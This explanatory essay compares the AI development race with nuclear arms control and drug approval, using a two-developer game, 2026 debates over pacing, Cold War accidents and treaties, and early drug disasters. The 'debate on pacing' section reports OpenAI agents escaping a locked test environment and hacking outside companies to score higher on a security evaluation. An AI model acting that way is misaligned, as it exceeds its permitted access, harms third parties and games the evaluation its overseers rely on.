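# Nuclear weapons, drug approval and finance as precedents for the AI race

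## What a technology race is, and how AI developers are racing

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the people building it think the competition makes the result more dangerous. They argue that a developer who stops to test and repair a system falls behind one who doesn't, so everyone stops less than they would like. Competition has led people to take risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads to counter each other, drug makers sold medicines that nobody had properly tested, and banks made riskier loans because their competitors were making them. These episodes led to arms control treaties, drug approval and bank supervision, and people who want to govern AI now borrow from all three. Critics reply that none of the three fits AI.

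A race is a contest in which arriving first, or at least not late, is worth much more than arriving later. Two inventors seeking the same patent are in a race because only the first to file can get it. Plenty of competition is not a race. Two bakeries on one street can both do well, and opening two months earlier gives no lasting advantage.

A race to the bottom begins when rivals lower their standards in turn, each because it expects the others to do so. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how one AI firm cuts its safety effort to improve its odds of winning, which gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs. These cuts may cause outside harm, which is damage to people other than the developer who took the risk, including people with no part in the race (economists call this an "externality"). A developer that considers only its own profit has no reason to take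 this harm into account.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush AI into use for advantage and so raise the risk of releasing unsafe systems. It tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That figure is an average of their beliefs, not a measured frequency. With practical safeguards in place, their estimate fell below 10%, while their estimates for five other risks stayed above 10%.

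### A game with two developers

In a simple game that illustrates this logic, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, they move at the same speed and each wins half the time. A hasty developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each hasty developer also adds a 10% chance of an accident, in which case each developer loses 150, whoever caused it. Each cell of the table gives the average result for the developer choosing the row, then for its rival.

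| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50, 50 | 5, 65 |
| **Hasty** | 65, 5 | 20, 20 |

If both developers are careful, they share the prize equally on average, winning 50 each, with no risk of an accident. If only one is hasty, it wins 80 on average, but a 10% chance of losing 150 in an accident subtracts 15, leaving 65. Its careful rival wins 20 on average and has the same expected loss of 15, leaving 5. If both are hasty, neither has an advantage, so each again wins 50 on average. But the chance of an accident rises to 20%, so each has an expected loss of 30, leaving 20.

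If its rival is careful, a developer gets 65 by rushing and 50 by taking care. If its rival rushes, it gets 20 by rushing and 5 by taking care. Rushing is 15 better either way, so both developers rush and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the label. It presents the same kind of table as a fair picture of what supporters of racing believe, but argues that they overrate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

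The dilemma also depends on how much a developer would lose in an accident. Haste raises a developer's expected winnings by 30, from 50 to 80 against a careful rival or from 20 to 50 against a hasty one. It also raises the developer's expected loss by a tenth of what it would lose in an accident. The gain and the added loss are equal when an accident would lose the developer 300, and above that, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. If each developer would lose 400, for example, haste against a careful rival would yield only 40, compared with 50 for care, and self-interest alone would keep both of them careful. Theorists disagree about how far this result extends to richer models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that a high enough risk of disaster rules out permanent racing, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*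 (2025) the players race however large the catastrophe.

Harm to outsiders explains how a race can be reckless even when the total damage is enormous. Suppose an accident also causes the public a loss of 1,000. Each hasty developer then imposes an expected loss of 100 on outsiders, equal to the whole prize, but the numbers in the table stay the same because the developers don't bear that loss.

A treaty that commits both developers to taking care raises each one's payoff from 20 to 50. But it doesn't change the incentive to cheat, since a developer that cheats while its rival complies still gets 65. Treaties therefore rely on verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, and on penalties for those caught cheating. Cheating gains a developer 15, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 30 to deter cheating.

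Pre-market approval reduces the advantage of haste. A maker may not sell a product until it has shown a regulator that the product is safe and works. If a hasty developer has to wait for the same tests as a careful one, it wins only half the time. Haste against a careful rival then has an expected payoff of 35, compared with 50 for care. The rule can work even if it is imperfect, because with these numbers care is the better choice once a hasty developer's chance of beating a careful one drops below 65%. But the regulator needs authority over both developers, which is difficult when they are in different countries.

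Capital and liability rules increase the developer's own loss from an accident. A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money, which absorbs losses first. A liability rule makes whoever causes damage pay for it. If a hasty developer in the game had to cover its rival's loss of 150 as well as its own, it would lose 300 in an accident, and haste and care would be equally good choices. Any additional charge for harm to the public would make care the better choice. The weakness of these rules is that a company can't lose more than it has. A company with only 200 to lose treats every larger accident as a loss of 200, which is too small to make it choose care.

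The game has only two players, who each move once. The prize does not shrink when both go slowly, so the table does not account for patients who die waiting for a cure that AI might have found sooner. The numbers are also not based on measurements of any real company.

### Who is racing, and for what

Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX (which now houses Elon Musk's xAI) in the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Chinese companies sell powerful models that are often cheaper than the American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits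 back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

The most visible prize is money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) describes a race for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Much of the wider economy also has a stake. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40% of the US stock market's value was tied to the expectation that AI will pay off.

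Governments compete for power and security. President Donald Trump expressed this view in September 2026, when he played down calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". OpenAI cites both commercial and national motives. In its memo of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

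None of this yet makes AI a race in the strict sense, because customers can switch from one model to another. The stronger reason to think that arriving first matters is that AI has begun to do AI research. Axios reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In late November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If each model speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. The research could also move faster than anyone can check the results. AI's role in AI research therefore worries both people who want to win the race and people who want to slow it.

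### The debate on pacing

During the summer of 2026, calls for a slowdown spread from critics of the industry to its own staff. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security evaluation.

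An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed a week later, with signatories including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its reasoning is the same as in the two-developer game: each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

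Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued for pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were the acceleration that comes from AI building AI and the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and speed limits among developers in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that when people proposed a pause in 2023, it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He thinks there is now plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly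 reduce the risk.

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis added that the details needed working through.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show the plan to be a bid for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In the game, a developer that slows down while its rival stays hasty ends up with 5. Anthropic has since slowed down a little, delaying its next model by at least six weeks. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry design its own rules and pointed out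 that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, which would go much further than pacing.

Beijing also objected to Amodei's plan. He had asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A foreign ministry spokesman answered that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The complaint seems partly justified, since the plan invites China to cooperate while withholding the means of catching up. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only because the United States is ahead, and that if they slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

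On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. One of the speed limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. He still rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not win the race, the benefits of AI are great and safe AI is possible. He also argues that competition can improve safety. He writes that job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". His evidence for it is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he grants that the race to the bottom is real.

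OpenAI's memo of the same day proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, now arguing more specifically that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which large developers can absorb and the makers of small custom models cannot. By then eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay, with a voluntary accord reached at the White House but no new laws, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

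People in this debate hold four positions on whether AI should be governed like older technologies and industries. Some compare AI to nuclear weapons and want rival states to limit it through treaties that each side can verify. Others compare it to medicines and want developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. Amodei came close to this position in June 2026, when he called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A third group compares AI to banking and wants continuous supervision of companies whose failures would spread to everyone else. Amodei's September essay cites bank supervisors as the precedent for embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. A fourth group rejects all three comparisons,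 arguing that AI is too different for borrowed rules to work, and that such rules would protect the largest developers or let China take the lead.

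## The case for treating AI like nuclear weapons: rivalry limited by treaty

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons take two lessons from the Cold War. The first is that racing to build the weapons put countries at risk of accidents with their own arsenals. The second is that governments that deeply distrusted each other still agreed on limits, some of which lasted for decades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most scholars in this field do not call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI, unlike a warhead, has uses across the economy. They use nuclear history to describe how rivals behave, to learn from plans that failed, and to recall that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously.

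### How rivalry made the weapons programmes dangerous

The British government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could stop it, and hoped that success would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. The programme needed plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen, and both came from two reactors at Windscale in north-west England. To get more out of the reactors, engineers shaved metal from the cooling fins of the fuel cans, because the metal absorbed neutrons needed for production. They also loaded cartridges of a flammable lithium alloy. In October 1957 operators carried out a routine heating of one reactor to release energy stored in its graphite core. Their instruments did not cover the hottest places, and the core caught fire. The fire spread radioactive iodine over the countryside, and the authorities banned milk from about 500 square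 kilometres of farmland. Researchers later estimated that the fire caused around 240 cancers. Investigators never settled which cartridge caught fire first, so the link to the extra production remains unproven, but the changes had reduced the safety margins of a reactor the bomb programme depended on.

Secrecy endangered people around the Mayak plant in the Urals, where the Soviet Union made its first plutonium. From 1949 the plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, and villagers downstream kept drinking the water because nobody warned them. On 29 September 1957, the cooling failed on a tank of liquid waste and the tank exploded. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, some of them more than a year later, without explaining why. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. The CIA heard of it within a few years and also kept quiet.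 The secrecy kept people from protecting themselves and kept engineers elsewhere from learning what could go wrong in a waste tank.

The United States tested designs before it understood them. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device containing solid hydrogen-bomb fuel, and less than seven months later the Americans tested a much larger one, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had expected to contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra tritium when fast neutrons hit it, and the tritium fed the explosion. Fallout reached more than 200 people on inhabited islands. It also reached the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and the boat's radio operator died that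 September.

From the late 1950s the US Air Force also put readiness ahead of safety. It feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground (the Soviet missile force was much smaller than Americans believed), so it kept some in the air carrying live hydrogen bombs. On 24 January 1961 one of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One of the bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The flights continued for seven more years, until crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium on the territory of two allies.

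In these four cases, the pressure of rivalry led people to take a particular risk, and those who suffered were mostly their own citizens or bystanders. Rivalry is not the only cause of nuclear accidents. The worst, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened at a power station.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect an AI race to create the same kind of pressure. They see two dangers familiar from earlier arms races, being overtaken by the rival and setting off a war. They add a third that nuclear weapons never posed, that people could lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. They also call current estimates of what AI systems can do imprecise and often wrong, which resembles the mistaken yield prediction for Castle Bravo. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an AI system that exceeds its predicted abilities could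 go on acting.

### The limits that rivals accepted

The first and most ambitious proposal failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control uranium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would eventually give up its bombs. Hatz cites historians who describe the years around 1946 as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

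The two sides disagreed about who should move first. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before any controls began. According to one study in Hatz's review, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They tested their own bomb in 1949.

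Castle Bravo had alarmed people around the world about fallout, and in late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each suspended nuclear testing, without a treaty or inspections, while they negotiated a ban. They hurried to finish their experiments before the pause, so 1958 had more than 100 test explosions, the most of any year until then. The pause lasted almost three years. Then the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, announced that it would resume, and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history at 50 megatons. The Americans resumed underground tests within weeks but did not begin a full series in the atmosphere until the following April, so breaking the pause gave the Soviet Union a lead of several months.

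The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments want a faster way to communicate. During the crisis, one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. The agreement limited no weapons, but both sides accepted it because each was safer if the other could quickly explain an accident or a misunderstanding.

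Two months later the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could accept this ban because each could detect such tests from outside the others' borders. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need.

Some restraint required no agreement. In 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a soldier or an ally who seized one could not set it off without a code. The locks barely weakened the United States militarily and made it safer whatever the Soviet Union did. American officials described the idea in public that year, hoping that the Soviets would copy it. However, according to a study of nuclear safety cooperation summarised by Hatz, rivals can share simple ideas easily, but sharing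 more complex safety technology takes close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets.

The hotline and the locks avoid the cheating problem of the two-developer game, because neither side gains by abandoning them. People who want AI agreements often propose starting with such measures, which rivals can adopt before they trust each other.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited who could have the bomb. The five countries that had already tested one kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. In March 1963 Kennedy had said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. The treaty helped keep the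 number low, and so did the United States, which gave allies such as West Germany and Japan protection without bombs of their own and pressured South Korea and Taiwan into ending their weapons programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left.

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) also limited their own arsenals. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike (mutual assured destruction). Neither could expect to gain much from more launchers (the missiles and bombers that carry warheads), and both could save money by building fewer. They also restricted missile defences, because a country that could shield itself might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The deeper cuts came after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted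 to reduce the burden of military spending, took power in 1985.

| Agreement | Main limits on each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze the number of land- and submarine-based missile launchers | Formally ended in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites, later one | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers, falling to 2,250 | US Senate never ratified it |
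| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 launchers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed launchers | Expired in February 2026 |

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most governments keep the real figures secret, so these are estimates, which are updated as new information appears. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number in military stockpiles, about 9,745, has begun to rise again. China is among the countries adding warheads and has about 620, compared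 with 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile and 3,700 in the American one.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. In September 2025 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, offered to respect the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said that this sounded like a good idea, but Washington had sent no formal response when the treaty ran out (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The American government said it wanted a new and better treaty instead.

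*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed what might follow. Those six months ended in August. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

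On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that it contained no timetable. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition this time, which may have been the most hopeful sign. But Trump said that morning that China had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for stopping its build-up, and that this would be hard for him to do.

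Both countries could quickly expand their deployed arsenals because they have more warheads in storage than on their missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calculates that filling every missile and bomber would nearly double those arsenals, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could load bombs onto its aircraft within days or weeks and add perhaps 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. Without inspections and data exchanges, planners on each side will also tend to assume the worst about the other.

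### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

Nuclear treaties may have held the two sides back, or they may have recorded limits that both sides already wanted. If they only recorded those limits, an AI treaty would have to wait until the rivals wanted limits on AI.

There is good evidence that the balance mattered more. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, five years before SALT I, the first treaty to limit what the United States could build. The world total went on rising for 14 years after that treaty. Kristensen and colleagues note that the vast majority of the fall since then came in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and neither side needed so many weapons, though officials like to credit recent agreements. Some of the largest cuts required no negotiation. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most short-range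 nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits this account. Research that Hatz reviews contrasts it with the Baruch Plan of 1946 and argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. When the Baruch Plan was proposed, the United States had a nuclear monopoly that the Soviet Union was determined to end, so there was no balance of power for a treaty to formalize.

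Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says its binding limits restrained any Russian build-up of deployed weapons, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. She is defending her own treaty, but Russia's conduct after 2023 gives her some support. Russia no longer allowed inspections and was at war in Ukraine, yet the State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits, though it thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries had also planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. Such plans take decades to carry out, so a limit can influence what a country builds long after the political conditions that led it to sign have changed. Still, Russia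 might have stayed near the limits without a treaty because it lacked the money or the need to go further.

Nuclear treaties restrained what they covered, but the rivalry continued in whatever remained legal. After the 1963 test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, but each superpower went on to conduct more tests underground than it had conducted in total before the ban. Moving the tests underground spared the world a great deal of fallout. France and China did not sign, and they continued to test in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both sides put several warheads on each missile.

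An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs could have the same result, with developers putting more effort into better algorithms or the computing a model uses after training.

The end of New START could eventually settle part of the argument. If the US and Russian arsenals grow, the treaty was probably holding them down, although growth could also be a response to China's build-up. If they stay about the same size for years, the treaty was probably recording a balance. Ten months is too short to tell, especially since reloading the submarine force alone would take many months.

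### What the precedent suggests for AI

The best-known proposal is an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023. Other writers whose work Hatz reviews want to revive the Baruch Plan's stronger idea that an international body should control the dangerous work itself. They admit that this would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that the technology may require it.

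The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of inspecting all the nuclear material of countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agency could likewise begin with research and technical standards. Before it could inspect frontier developers, states would have to agree on what they are renouncing.

A second group of proposals treats advanced chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium and plutonium, which are needed to build a bomb. Frontier AI requires large numbers of these chips, and few companies can make them. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, proposes that participating states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly keep essential supplies such as chips from states that stay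 out. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries gave up a weapon in return for something useful.

It would also divide the world into members and outsiders, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty. It could fail as the Baruch Plan did if China saw it as a way to preserve an American lead. The lesson of one study in Hatz's review is that a rival will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Beijing has already made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals. So far the two governments are not discussing an exchange of chips for restraint. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when American officials opened talks on AI incidents in September 2026, they kept export controls on chips out of them.

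Another proposal is attractive because it relies on threats and so needs no treaty or trust. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain superintelligence and dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert interference and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Data centres are large and hard to protect, so each state would know that a bid for dominance would probably fail, and none would attempt it.

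The nuclear record only partly supports MAIM. Mutual assured destruction deters countries from using weapons they already have, but it did not stop anyone from building them. MAIM is meant to stop a rival from finishing an AI project. A government would have to recognise that the rival was close, attack in time, and accept the risk of retaliation. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China's first test in 1964 and decided not to. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and many historians think the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret programme.

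Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. They also warn that fear of a sudden shift in power, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. That would make a strategy of timely sabotage especially dangerous. Another paper in Hatz's review suggests that states should threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. That would protect the data centres that MAIM needs to leave exposed.

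The most modest proposal has made the most progress. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. After a summit in Washington that week, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for such alerts and hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November. They published almost identical descriptions of the arrangement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*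 (2026).

The reasoning is the same as for the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without anyone at OpenAI intending it. If such agents attacked a Chinese power grid or bank, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation that neither side wanted. Each country benefits from receiving such warnings, whichever is ahead in AI.

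A government has more reason to hesitate before sending an AI warning, because the warning reveals that it has lost control of a model and perhaps what the model can do. The 1963 agreement at least settled practical details such as the cable route and the equipment at each end. As of mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

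## The case for treating AI like medicines: proof of safety before sale

A government can bind all the companies in its country with a single law, whereas rival countries can limit each other only by agreement. Most rich countries have a law requiring medicines to be approved before sale, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces in the United States. People who want a similar rule for AI argue that AI developers now sell products first and learn about the dangers from their customers, as drug makers once did. Requiring approval largely ended that practice in medicine without ending competition among drug makers.

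### Four medicines that went on sale too soon

In 1937 many American companies sold sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, as tablets or powder. A salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid, so the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting but poisonous solvent. Massengill checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its Elixir Sulfanilamide but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. A few simple tests on animals would have exposed the poison. The elixir killed more than 100 people that autumn, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the label was false: an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. Competition played some part, since a liquid would have set Massengill apart from other sellers,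 but the company was not trying to beat a particular rival.

Under a 1906 law, the US government could inspect medicines and remove them only once they were on the market, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?*. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days, and it did not have to show that the drug worked.

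The next disaster happened even though vaccines had needed a federal licence since 1902. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in an enormous trial. Polio spread in summer and parents were frightened. A government committee deliberated for about two and a half hours, and five companies had licences by the end of the day. One of them, Cutter Laboratories of California, had failed to kill all the virus in some batches. Its vaccine, and the infections that spread from vaccinated children, paralysed more than 160 people and killed ten. The trial had required manufacturers to produce 11 batches in a row without live virus, but the government dropped that requirement for commercial production. The haste came mainly from the public and from officials who did not want to keep children waiting. The five companies were competitors, but they were making the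 same vaccine and got their licences together.

Thalidomide also reached the market without a race between companies. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in October 1957 as a sedative, claiming it was safe enough to take without a prescription, and women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies. Grünenthal was eager for sales and kept selling the drug after doctors reported nerve damage in patients, but it had no competitor close behind with a similar product. It withdrew thalidomide in West Germany in November 1961, days after a paediatrician publicly linked the drug to the defects.

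The William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time the 60 days were about to run out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete and asked for more data. She kept this up under heavy pressure from the company until the news arrived from Europe. The FDA knew of only 17 affected births in the United States. Some of the mothers had taken pills that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors as an "experiment", which the 1938 law allowed without the FDA's permission.

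Congress closed these gaps with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies had to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The FDA also gained authority over experiments on people, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market since 1938, it judged about three in ten to be ineffective. Many companies had been competing to sell medicines that did not work as labeled.

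The clearest race of the four came long after these laws, between two new painkillers meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older ones such as ibuprofen. Searle and Pfizer launched Celebrex in early 1999, and Merck followed with Vioxx a few months later. Merck spent about $160 million in 2000 advertising Vioxx to the American public. That year, a trial with about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning at the time, so it had to negotiate with Merck, and the label did not carry one until April 2002. In September 2004 a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that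 Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

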